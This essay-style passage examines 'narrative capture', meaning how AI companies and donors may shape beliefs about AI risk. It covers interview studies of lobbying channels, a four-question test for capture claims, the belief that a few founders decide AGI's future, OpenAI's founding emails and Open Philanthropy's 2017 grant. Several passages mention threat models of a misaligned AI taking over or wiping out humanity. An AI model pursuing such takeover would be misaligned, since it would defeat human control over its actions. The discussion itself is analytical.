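# Narrative capture: how powerful actors influence the debate about AI risk

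## What narrative capture is and how it could be shown

Narrative capture happens when a community's account of a problem comes to serve a powerful actor because that actor controls money, jobs, access or information the community depends on. Here the problem is the risk from artificial intelligence, especially from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions of AGI differ, and companies write their own. Many people who study AI risk worry about existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. AI companies and a few large donors pay for much of the work on these dangers and employ many of the people who do it. Critics with very different politics suspect that the resulting account of AI risk serves these companies and donors.

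The term has no settled definition. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a June 2026 conference paper by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, uses it in passing without defining it. The paper's own category is "epistemic capture", which covers industry's influence over research and the press. Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* uses "narrative power" to mean the use of storytelling and clout to make a chosen way of talking seem natural and to steer what researchers produce. The definition above is stricter than either because the word "because" makes it depend on why people accept an account. If they reached it by looking at the evidence, it is not narrative capture, even if it suits a company perfectly. The definition is also wider in one respect, since the powerful actor need not be a company. Goanta, Aletras and colleagues (2023), in *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)*,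 likewise warn of capture by special interest groups and by "visible voices in industry and academia alike".

### The actors and their stories

OpenAI, founded in San Francisco in 2015, makes ChatGPT. In 2021, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, grew out of DeepMind, a London company founded in 2010 and bought by Google in 2014. The donor to know about is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Its money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

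The AI safety community is a looser group of researchers, campaigners and policy staff. Many live around San Francisco Bay, and many arrived through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the Bay Area part of the community as focused on the possibility that superintelligent AI leads to human extinction. The community's members agree less than this description suggests. In interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety*, many experts held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by AI systems whose goals diverge from ours, but the interviewers also met more opposition to such views than they had expected.

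*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) sorts the competing accounts of AI risk into three groups and examines one text from each. The text from the proponents of existential risk is *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which predicts that a misaligned superintelligence would wipe out humanity and calls for an international "off switch" for its development. The accelerationist text is the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, which claims that technology and free markets solve every material problem and that regulators stand in the way. The critical AI scholars, represented by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), point to existing surveillance, exploited labour and racial bias, and hold that a community may refuse a technology altogether.

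Oldenburg and Papyshev mainly find that all three texts describe the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt the remedy on offer. This finding rests on three documents in the style of manifestos, which tend to be written with confidence. Sorting the stories is still useful because different people gain from each one. Andreessen, for example, invests in technology companies. A company that presents itself as the careful builder can profit from talk of catastrophe, though hardly from MIRI's version, whose remedy would shut that company down too. Oldenburg and Papyshev leave the question of how such stories reach lawmakers to later research.

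### What it is not

Regulatory capture is the older and better-studied idea. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, quoted in The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, describe regulation that is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. In the classic version, which goes back to the economist George Stigler in 1971, established firms welcome strict rules such as licences because these keep newcomers out. Later scholars also count cases where firms get rules weakened or blocked.

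Regulatory capture affects a rule or its enforcement, while narrative capture affects what people believe and can happen where no rule exists or is even under discussion. Either can occur without the other. For example, a legislature may exempt a firm whose story no one believes. The two concepts also have different weaknesses. Anyone who alleges regulatory capture must say what the public interest was. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests inferring it from the statutes Congress has passed, but this helps little with AI, where there are few statutes. Someone who alleges narrative capture must instead say what the community would otherwise have believed.

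Cultural capture happens when officials or experts adopt an industry's outlook through shared status, identity and social ties, without being paid to. The legal scholar James Kwak described it in finance. It starts to become narrative capture whenever the people they admire also hand out jobs or invitations. Lobbying is more open, at least in principle, because an official who meets a lobbyist knows whom the lobbyist represents and can discount the argument accordingly. Persuasion is ordinary if the same argument would have worked coming from a stranger with nothing to give or withhold.

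### The channels

The most direct evidence on how AI companies exert influence comes from *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* by Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), who conducted 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. They interviewed one current and one former congressional staffer, five researchers, six people at American advocacy groups, think tanks or foundations, and four people at European ones. They did not approach anyone then working at a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a table of mechanisms of influence and asked whether any were missing and which mattered most in AI policy. The study covered influence on policymakers, not on researchers or campaigners, though most of the same channels plausibly reach those groups too.

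Grants can change a field's prevailing view without changing anyone's mind. Suppose a funder supports ten researchers who already share its outlook and turns down ten who do not. Some years later, the first ten have students, publications and committee seats, and the field appears to have reached a consensus. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that industry does something like this, supporting people with "ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs" instead of paying anyone to change their views. Grants can also work more crudely, as an incentive. A researcher who needs a renewal picks the topic the funder likes and, after enough years on it, finds it important. Experts in ten of the 17 interviews named academic capture, which includes both processes.

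The prospect of a job in industry can influence what people believe before they take one. An expert at a think tank predicted that "whoever wrote the first [AI rules]" would be in great demand with industry, and a staffer who expects this has a reason to stay on good terms with future employers. Equity can be a stronger influence, because shares in an AI company gain value as the company grows. An employee with much of her savings in those shares who comes to think the company should slow down must either act against her financial interest or find reasons why it need not, and she can usually find them. The essay *What just happened?*, written from within the field, makes the more serious charge that researchers working on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) helped the three leading AGI companies push ahead "under the banner of safety". On that account, their work served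 the companies whatever they believed.

Most universities also lack the computing power to train large models, and companies decide who may examine the inner workings of theirs. Researchers therefore ask the questions that their access lets them answer, and gradually stop considering others. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, found the kind of gap this would produce. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences and found ten about threats to cognition and mental health among some 18,000 from 2025. None of the ten were about people losing skills by relying on AI. But they list industry's capture of academic research as only one of five possible causes, along with legal duties, commercial incentives, the difficulty of detecting such harms and the appeal of easier problems, and they acknowledge that the list rests heavily on their own perception.

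A company that controls information can influence outsiders even if they neither depend on it nor defer to it. Outsiders reason from the facts they have, so if the company chose those facts, they can reason honestly and still reach the conclusion it wants. Experts raised this in nine interviews. One pointed to OpenAI disclosing less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, at a time when other developers were still publishing such data. Another described companies selectively sharing examples of responsible use so that officials would see less need for rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to those with expertise, and that the dominant technology companies that supply it have a stake in the outcome.

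Status matters because people who cannot judge a technical claim judge the speaker instead. Experts raised status in seven interviews. One said that executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside experts as "old" and hold up "the builders" as the only people who understand the technology. Another described politicians who want to stand near "the cool tech CEO". According to Oxford Political Review, 13 of the 22 reported guests at Senator Chuck Schumer's closed meeting on AI in September 2023 were technology chief executives.

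The media also came up in seven interviews, where experts mentioned sponsored articles and events that companies host with news outlets. Birhane and colleagues cite a count in which The New York Times quoted representatives of technology companies 67% of the time and those of civil society 6%. Readers who hear mostly from companies will tend to assume that the companies' concerns are the only ones. Two of the experts, however, said that some outlets can be "super anti-tech". The companies' opponents can use the media too. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer reported on an event in Berkeley where people who make videos about romance novels or tech tips got advice on how to warn their audiences that rogue AI could end humanity.

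The last channel is the vocabulary of policy debate, which is the hardest to notice from inside. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, argues that people who think AGI is inevitable built the shared language of AI policy, and that anyone who uses other terms is marked as an outsider. To get a hearing, newcomers use the accepted words and take on some of the assumptions behind them. Salvaggio doubts that AGI is coming, but his point about vocabulary does not depend on that. He describes the AI risk community as well-meaning experts, not cynics or frauds. His observation overlaps with what Wei and colleagues call agenda-setting, the mechanism that came up most often in their interviews (15 of 17). The experts they interviewed described companies talking of an "AI arms race" with China or presenting safety as opposed to innovation. These experts also worried that voluntary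 measures, such as Anthropic's 2023 policy for managing the risks of more capable models, determine in advance what a law on the subject would look like. Wei and colleagues add that agenda-setting is not always harmful.

How much do the counts prove? The interviewees had the table of mechanisms in front of them, which makes it likelier that they would name what was on it. Wei and colleagues did not draw the sample at random, and partly found people through referrals. Fifteen interviews out of 17 therefore means that agenda-setting is on the minds of people who watch AI policy for a living, and it would be a mistake to read it as a rate. What interviews do well is bring out practices that leave no public trace, and supply cases that others can check. They cannot show that an official would have voted differently, and an expert who sees a company at work on a senator's staff does not thereby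 see a belief change. The interviewees seem to have felt the difference themselves. They named channel after channel, yet most of them did not think that American AI policy was captured at the time. (Advocacy, which is to say lobbying and its relatives, came second with 13 interviews, and political donations and gifts came up in only four.)

Counting instances of capture in news reports is also difficult. Birhane and colleagues had pairs of annotators look for 27 mechanisms of capture in 100 articles, and found 249 instances. Before discussing their disagreements, the two annotators had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and had none in common in 35. The team collected 25 of the articles from a private forum where researchers shared stories on this subject. They say they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs.

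### Four questions for any accusation

An accusation of narrative capture is a claim about causes, and it takes four questions to test one:

1. Who gains if people believe this account?
2. Through which channel could the beneficiary have influenced them?
3. Whose belief or conduct changed, and when?
4. Would they have believed it anyway?

Most accusations answer the first question and only hint at the second. The same has long been true of accusations of regulatory capture. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) describes several generations of research that found partial correlations but had great difficulty demonstrating more. The Tobin Project has published the judgement that selective history and simple correlations are no longer enough.

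Two of Wei and colleagues' experts independently raised the case of Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs known as a critic of the technology industry. He acquired a stake in the French AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company. Three of the four questions can be answered here, which is more than for most accusations. Mistral stood to gain, the channel was his shareholding and role at the company, and, by the experts' account, his conduct changed after he acquired the stake. The fourth question, whether he would have lobbied for the provision anyway, remains open. A former minister might well favour a lighter rule for France's most promising AI company without owning any of it. To find out, one would want his views on the provision from before he held shares, or the views of similar officials who never held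 any. The case also concerns only one man and one clause. Showing that a whole community's account had shifted would require the same evidence for many people.

### Sincerity, interest and truth

The fourth question is hard because sincere belief and self-interest often lead people to say the same things. Someone who believes that AGI is coming, that it could be catastrophic and that careful people had better build it first might found a company, raise billions, warn the public and ask for regulation. Someone who only wants to be rich and important might do all of these things too.

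Bayes' rule shows how much a statement should change a listener's belief that the speaker is sincere. The listener multiplies the earlier odds of sincerity by the probability that a sincere person would make the statement, divided by the probability that a self-interested person would. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of sincere founders and 80% of self-interested ones would warn about AI risk. The ratio is about 1.1, so a listener who began at even odds ends at 53%. If a founder instead did something that 10% of sincere founders and 1% of self-interested ones would do, the ratio would be ten and the listener would end at 91%. Public statements about AI risk are weak evidence of sincerity because sincere and self-interested people make much the same ones.

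The calculation oversimplifies by treating sincerity and self-interest as competing explanations. People come to believe wholeheartedly what benefits them. Someone's evident sincerity is therefore good evidence that they aren't lying, but no evidence that they haven't been captured.

One observation that does separate the cases is a statement made before the interest existed. Oldenburg and Papyshev trace the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI improves itself over and over, to a 1966 paper by I. J. Good, so today's companies did not invent it, although they may have done much to spread it. Similarly, essays a founder wrote before having a financial interest in AI can show that money did not create the founder's belief, though money could still help sustain it.

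Personal sacrifices are another kind of evidence about motive. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (September 2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that racing ahead at all costs seems absurd, and reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon was leaving Anthropic. Pachocki's remark is compatible with nearly any motive. Giving up a job at a leading AI company is harder to explain by self-interest, though a dramatic exit can bring attention and new offers. It is also little evidence about the colleagues who stayed.

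Private documents can help show narrative capture when they differ from an actor's public position. Wei and colleagues note that many industry players who support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Such documents mostly become public through leaks and lawsuits, and whoever releases them chooses which ones to release. Last, one can ask people with no stake. If retired academics or specialists in neighbouring fields look at the same material and reach the same view, money seems less necessary to explain it. Such people are hard to find. An executive at an American advocacy group told Wei and colleagues that few credible leaders on AI policy are both unaffiliated with industry and unlikely to seek a job there after working in government. An outsider who learned the subject from company publications is also less independent than she looks.

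None of this settles whether a warning is true. A drug company profits from saying that its vaccine works, but researchers use clinical trials to find out whether it does. Tobacco companies also profited from saying that cigarettes were safe, and epidemiologists showed that they were wrong by studying smokers. The charge that extinction warnings are a corporate strategy could be correct in every detail about the companies without changing the probability of extinction.

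A speaker's motive affects how much weight their testimony deserves. Testimony is evidence to the extent that the speaker would have said something else if the facts were different. If a company would announce a grave danger whether or not there was one, its announcement is not evidence either way. Listeners should keep the view they held before hearing it, and have no reason to conclude that the danger is imaginary. The same reasoning applies to companies that say their products are safe and to people who allege capture. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of corporate actors, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose accusations of regulatory capture seem to serve their own interests.

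## 2010 to 2019: the belief that a few founders would decide the future

In the 2010s a small number of people set out to build AGI, or to make it safe, and many of them believed that whoever built it first would decide the future. If they were right, the head of the winning company would be a pivotal actor, a person whose choices determine how the arrival of AGI turns out. Transformer's 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies* traces the whole AI safety field to a similar idea, that a small group of very smart people with enough money and computing power can save the world. The belief could be true, but it is relevant to narrative capture because it flatters and enriches the people it is about, and several of them helped to spread it.

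### The argument

The argument has four premises. AGI is coming, whether or not any particular company builds it. The first company to build it gains a lead that nobody else can close. That company's values shape what the system does. And one person controls the company. If all four hold, that person's character matters more than almost anything else about AI.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats AGI as a family of related concepts and attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when it will arrive to differences in definition. The demanding definitions describe systems that match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. This ambiguity makes the argument easier to accept. AGI is likely to arrive soon under a modest definition, while the first system to meet a demanding one could plausibly change everything. Someone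 who takes the date from the modest definition and the consequences from the demanding one reaches a stronger conclusion than either definition supports.

The premise about values depends on the builder being able to make the system do what they intend. MIRI's central worry is that nobody can. If MIRI is right, kind and cruel founders who rush ahead get the same result, and a founder's character matters only because it affects how carefully the company proceeds and whether it is willing to stop.

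Putting numbers on the premises shows how much each one matters. The figures here are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. Let the probability that AGI arrives in the period under discussion be 0.5. Let the probability that the first builder then decides the outcome, which covers both the lead and the builder's values, be 0.8. Let the probability that one person controls that builder be 0.7, and the probability that a replacement in the same job would choose differently 0.8. Each figure assumes that the earlier conditions hold, so they multiply:

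0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.22

That is a 22% chance that one person's choices settle the matter. Other readers will put in other figures.

| View | AGI arrives | First builder decides | One person controls it | Replacement would differ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the argument | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 22% |
| Doubts the lead | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 2.8% |
| Thinks executives replaceable | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 5.6% |
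| Has both doubts | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7% |
| Has both doubts, but is certain of AGI | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.4% |
| Thinks AGI unlikely, grants the rest | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 4.5% |

Doubts about both the lead and the person cut the result from 22% to 0.7%, even if the estimated chance of AGI stays the same. Someone certain that AGI is coming can even get a lower figure than someone who thinks it unlikely. So someone can take AGI very seriously and still think it matters little who runs OpenAI.

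The 22% is also only the chance that somebody is pivotal. The chance for a particular executive is lower, because his company must also get there first. With four equally placed companies, it is under 6%. A believer can reply that even 0.7% is a great deal when everyone's future is at stake. That seems right only up to a point, because legislators, senior researchers and rival executives may have similar chances, and then there is no reason to arrange everything around one man.

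### Would the lead be decisive, and is the executive hard to replace?

The argument that one company could gain a decisive lead depends on AI doing AI research. Suppose the leading company is six months ahead when its systems take over most of its research, and that research then runs ten times faster. By the time the runner-up reaches the same point, the leader will have done work that would have taken five years at the old pace. It might then use its lead to make sure that nobody catches up.

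But the runner-up speeds up too, six months later, so the outcome depends on what the leader can do in that time. Experiments still need chips, employees change jobs and take what they know with them, and a government might step in. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) recounts that Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, has himself listed things that slow down even a very intelligent system, including the speed of the physical world, the need for data and constraints from humans.

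Past leads in AI did not last, which is weak evidence against the belief that a few founders would decide the future. DeepMind started five years before OpenAI, and OpenAI started about five years before Anthropic, yet all three are now rivals. The evidence is weak because the belief is about a lead at the moment when AI takes over research, and no earlier lead came at that moment.

Founders choose the first staff, the legal structure and the investors, and these choices can outlast them. Founders can also be very hard to remove. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he was back within days. But being hard to remove doesn't make a founder irreplaceable. How much a founder matters depends on the chance that somebody else in the job would have chosen differently, and anyone in that job faces the same competitors and the same bills for computing power.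 Investors would notice if a successor slowed down alone and lost ground.

### The 2013 conversation

On 27 October 2013, five people spent a day arguing over several of these premises. According to MIRI's summary (2014), two of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, worked at MIRI. The others were Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there.

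In an edited transcript from MIRI (2014), Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be handling "AI friendliness", the problem of building AI whose goals are good for people, and that MIRI's mission was therefore to "just go do it". The successful project did not have to take place at MIRI, he said, but it would have to be far more careful from the start than any AI project he knew of. He did not expect a series of increasingly serious accidents from which people could learn, because he thought the worst problems would appear only after a self-improving AI went "Foom", his word for a sudden, runaway increase in ability.

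Karnofsky asked whether MIRI needed to be in charge. He thought the problem was far too big for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained himself, and that it should become an academic field like string theory. He also pointed out that people had agreed before to hold back on dangerous technologies, often with governments taking control of them. Yudkowsky replied that he would find this more attractive if he could picture a world where everyone knew how to build a friendly AI but nobody had known how to build AGI five years earlier, implying that careless builders would get there first. Muehlhauser conceded that it was quite reasonable to ask how a nonprofit team could get there before the rest of the world.

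Amodei questioned Yudkowsky's claim to rare skill. Yudkowsky had said that people who propose designs for friendly AI don't attack their own ideas the way computer security experts routinely do. Amodei objected that this was circular, because all the examples came from a field that barely existed and whose importance was in dispute, and he asked for an example from another field. Yudkowsky answered that he did not care whether he had special skills. He was going by his observation that almost nobody else was working on the problem, and he would happily accept that he was wrong if the National Security Agency turned out to have been working on it for ten years.

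Amodei took the subject seriously enough to spend a day on it long before he had a stake in Anthropic, so the stake cannot have created his interest. He found some of Yudkowsky's scenarios implausible, and he and Karnofsky thought it relatively easy to get people to rally behind safety. He did not present himself as the man to build AGI, but seven years later he left OpenAI to found a company that would try. He may have changed his mind because the technology had changed, because of what he had seen at OpenAI, or because the argument was by then about people like him. We can't tell which from the transcript.

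### OpenAI against Google, and the founders against each other

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes an email of 25 May 2015 in which Altman told Elon Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. He added that if it was going to happen anyway, it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first".

Altman's email contains most of the pivotal argument. He argued that AGI was inevitable but that who would build it was undecided and mattered a great deal. On this view, founding another company to build a dangerous technology is a precaution. The two claims are harder to reconcile than Altman made it seem. If competition is strong enough that nobody can stop AGI, it probably also limits how differently one builder can behave from another.

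Musk particularly feared DeepMind and its co-founder Demis Hassabis. In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*. Musk was a competitor, so his description of Hassabis is not evidence of what Hassabis wanted.

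OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its president, Greg Brockman, hoped that it would move the conversation towards humanity winning instead of any one company. According to OpenAI's own timeline, the founders realised in early 2017 that computing power would take billions of dollars. That July its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially every year, although he thought less than $10 billion would be enough to build AGI. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) gives OpenAI's own figures for the nonprofit's early donations: Musk gave under $45 million, and other donors gave over $90 million. Musk wrote in one email that the project needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

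The founders therefore discussed setting up a for-profit company, and their discussion of who should control AGI shifted to which founder would control it. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted to be chief executive, hold a majority of the shares and initially control the board, and he withheld funding during the talks.

On 20 September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever sent an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", a passage quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. He had said that he did not want such control, they wrote, but in the negotiation he had shown that it was extremely important to him. An extract in *OpenAI Email Archives* gives their reasoning. OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". Musk feared one under Hassabis, and so did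 they, which made it a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. (Tom's Hardware credits the phrase to Musk, but it is Brockman and Sutskever who use it here.)

They had doubts about Altman too. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes them asking him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also asked how it connected to his political goals. Musk answered the same day that he had had enough. In the email, reproduced in Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to stay, because otherwise he was a fool giving them free money for a start-up. He later left and, according to OpenAI, said that Google needed a relevant competitor and that he would build one himself.

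The founders discussed dictatorship as a practical danger in these private messages, which is good evidence that Brockman and Sutskever believed the argument. They may also have been acting in their own interest, because a case against control by Musk was also a case for keeping control themselves. Brockman wrote in his notes that autumn that the two of them "truly want the b-corp", a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, according to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out*. OpenAI adds that they were open to staying with the nonprofit if it could raise enough money. These documents became public through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's defence, so each side chose which passages to quote.

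The people who feared a dictatorship made a private pact instead of writing rules that would bind whoever was in charge. Altman would become chief executive and would step down if Brockman and Sutskever both asked him to, according to a 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which the blogger Zvi quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all confirmed that the pact existed, though Brockman called it informal and Altman disputed the reporters' description of it. When the board learned of the pact, it was alarmed that its chief executive had in effect appointed a second board.

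### The promise to help a rival

OpenAI's 2018 charter contained a more serious safeguard. The company promised to stop competing with a rival project that cared about safety, and start helping it, if that project came close to building AGI first. People at the company called this the merge-and-assist clause. It follows from the pivotal argument, because if the aim is for a careful builder to win, a company should be willing to lose to one. A founder who mainly wants to win has little reason to write such a clause, unless he expects never to have to honour it.

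In 2019 OpenAI negotiated a large investment from Microsoft. According to the New Yorker article, Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, the first of which was to keep this clause, and Altman agreed. In June, with the deal about to close, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger by OpenAI. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud and got a colleague to confirm it. Altman says he does not remember this.

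Amodei now runs one of OpenAI's chief competitors, and his account reached Zvi's readers at second hand. If he describes the provision accurately, it made the promise depend on the consent of an investor with strong reasons to refuse. OpenAI could still have stopped competing and helped a rival without merging, so Amodei's "eighty per cent" reflects his anger as much as the contract. The episode also counts against the premise that one person controls the builder, because whoever pays for the computing power also has a say. In June 2025 Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started". OpenAI kept competing, although Farrow and Marantz note that this was arguably the moment, under its charter, to stop and start cooperating.

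### Who gains from the belief

The belief that a few founders will decide the future lets a founder argue that others should accept his control, because somebody will control AGI and the next candidate may be worse. It also helps him recruit. Altman told early recruits that OpenAI would stay a pure nonprofit, and programmers took large pay cuts to work there. Zvi thinks that the feeling of being the good guys was perhaps the main selling point when the company was starting. That feeling later helped OpenAI keep staff too. In 2023 it announced a "superalignment" team to keep very capable AI under control and pledged the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, told The New Yorker that it was "a pretty effective retention tool". Four people who worked on the team or closely with it put its actual share at 1 or 2%.

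The belief also helps fundraisers. In the summer of 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. When they asked for evidence he said, "I've heard things." He promised to send one official evidence but never did. Altman says he does not recall describing China's efforts in exactly this way. OpenAI executives also discussed setting countries against one another as funders. Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, described the aim as a prisoner's dilemma in which every country pays for fear of being left out. He said this "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous". Brockman says he was not serious. The executives dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting, another sign that the person at the top doesn't decide alone.

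The fact that the founders gained from the belief does not prove that they invented it for that purpose. Altman wrote on his blog in 2015 that a superhuman AI might wipe people out simply because it was pursuing some other goal, and Yudkowsky held his views when he stood to gain far less money. But Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, told interviewers that it is hard for an outsider to know how far to trust motives that "tend to lead to the same outcomes as deliberate power-seeking". Another researcher, Daniel Filan, compared the situation to one in which the founders of the three biggest oil companies were all deeply worried about climate change.

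### The argument that ends all others

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, makes a more basic objection, to the use of AGI as an argument at all. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over every other. Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed the climate harm from data centres by arguing that humans are not set up to solve climate change and that AGI is the best hope. People can dismiss nearly any harm this way, by saying that a machine that will solve everything outweighs it. Because nobody can say how the machine will do so, nobody can check whether the harm is worth accepting.

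AI Now also argues that the promise of AGI keeps money flowing into computing power, which a handful of companies control. It says warnings about existential risk have the same effect because they make flawed systems look all-powerful. It cites a press report that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defines AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. This definition differs greatly from the related ones that forecasters use, and it shows how freely a company can define a term on which its own importance depends.

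The institute is more convincing on how people use the idea of AGI than on whether AGI will come. Its main evidence on the second question is a March 2025 survey in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Many of them could still expect AGI from those approaches plus something new. If AGI would change everything, giving it a high priority would be reasonable. But it is unreasonable to treat AGI as certain and too important to weigh against anything else, because the 0.5 in the calculation above could be 0.1 and pursuing AGI has real drawbacks.

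### Two essays by chief executives

Barkett's study examines how company leaders describe AGI to the public through a close reading of two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (about a thousand words) and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (about ten thousand). Barkett chose essays of the same type, published within weeks of each other by the heads of competing firms, so that whatever they share is less likely to come from one man's personality. He looked for rhetorical moves that appear in both.

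Barkett found four moves in the essays. First, both authors distance themselves from prophecy before making prophecies of their own. Amodei writes that he is put off by AI leaders who talk as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation, but he goes on to foresee a doubled human lifespan and the defeat of most diseases. Second, both present AGI as the next stage of history, which obscures the decisions of particular firms and investors. Third, Barkett says that when either author admits a risk, the admission changes nothing in the forecast that follows. He calls the fourth move "implicit indispensability". The essays leave out competitors, revenue and investors, and Amodei names Anthropic only twice, but readers will associate the future they describe with the firms building the technology.

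This last finding needs some caution. If naming the company counts as self-promotion and leaving it out counts as implicit indispensability, it is hard to see what an executive could write that would count against the thesis. Barkett also has no comparison group, such as essays by academics who expect AGI or by executives in other industries. He accepts that imitation and shared market pressure may explain part of the similarity. He does not claim that readers were persuaded, so of the four questions for any accusation of capture, he addresses who gains but leaves open whose belief changed.

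His main conclusion is that the two essays are alike because the two men hold the same position, despite their different characters and attitudes to risk. If their actions are alike for the same reason, a replacement would mostly do the same, and the 0.8 in the pivotal argument's calculation falls towards 0.2. But essays are a weak guide to decisions, and the quarrel over the merge-and-assist clause suggests that Altman and Amodei differed on at least one important decision.

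### What it costs the executives

The belief made the founders suspicious of one another, as their 2017 emails show. By 2026 it was also part of how an angry public saw them. In the early hours of 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters and reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack that included the names and home addresses of other AI executives. According to Transformer, he had written online about existential risk and posted on the chat server of the campaign group PauseAI, which condemned the attack. Within two days, police arrested two more people, who had no reported connection to him, for shooting at the house.

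Many of the people who cheered on social media appear to have had nothing to do with AI safety. The journalist Brian Merchant attributed the reaction to a story in which billionaire AI executives are "uniquely powerful actors" who answer to almost nobody. The founders had told their recruits and donors a similar story, but with the hope that the right founder would make it turn out well. It is hard to say how much of the hostility comes from this story, because social media users also celebrated the killing of a health insurance executive in December 2024, and they did not think he would decide the future of humanity.

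## 2015 to 2022: grants, jobs and friendships in a small field

Anyone who believed that the first builder of AGI would decide the future had a reason to get close to the likely builders. Between 2015 and 2022, the main donor in AI safety and many of the field's best-known researchers did so.

Alignment researchers had few other sources of funding. Until quite recently most academics regarded their work as "very fringe", David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, and American funding agencies still have little interest in supporting it. Transformer gets most of its own money from Coefficient Giving. *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis of the field's money and research, describes a "one-donor field" that lasted until government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. That donor must be Open Philanthropy,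 as Coefficient Giving was then called.

### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could spend as it saw fit. Holden Karnofsky, by then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017), OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this arrangement in response.

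Open Philanthropy said openly that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money, above all from the chance to influence how OpenAI handled safety and governance. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research, close study of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

Open Philanthropy wanted close ties to an organisation that was trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. It argued that such an organisation could give safety researchers a place to work, make concern about AI risk more respectable and help shape policy if transformative AI looked close. It also argued that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably be "an extraordinarily important organization", with far more influence than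 groups that only tried to reduce the risk.

A donor who reasons this way ends up giving the most to the people building the technology it worries about. In October 2017, MIRI got $3.75 million over three years, an eighth as much as OpenAI, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2017). Part of the gap arose because Open Philanthropy is often reluctant to provide too large a share of any group's budget, and OpenAI had other donors.

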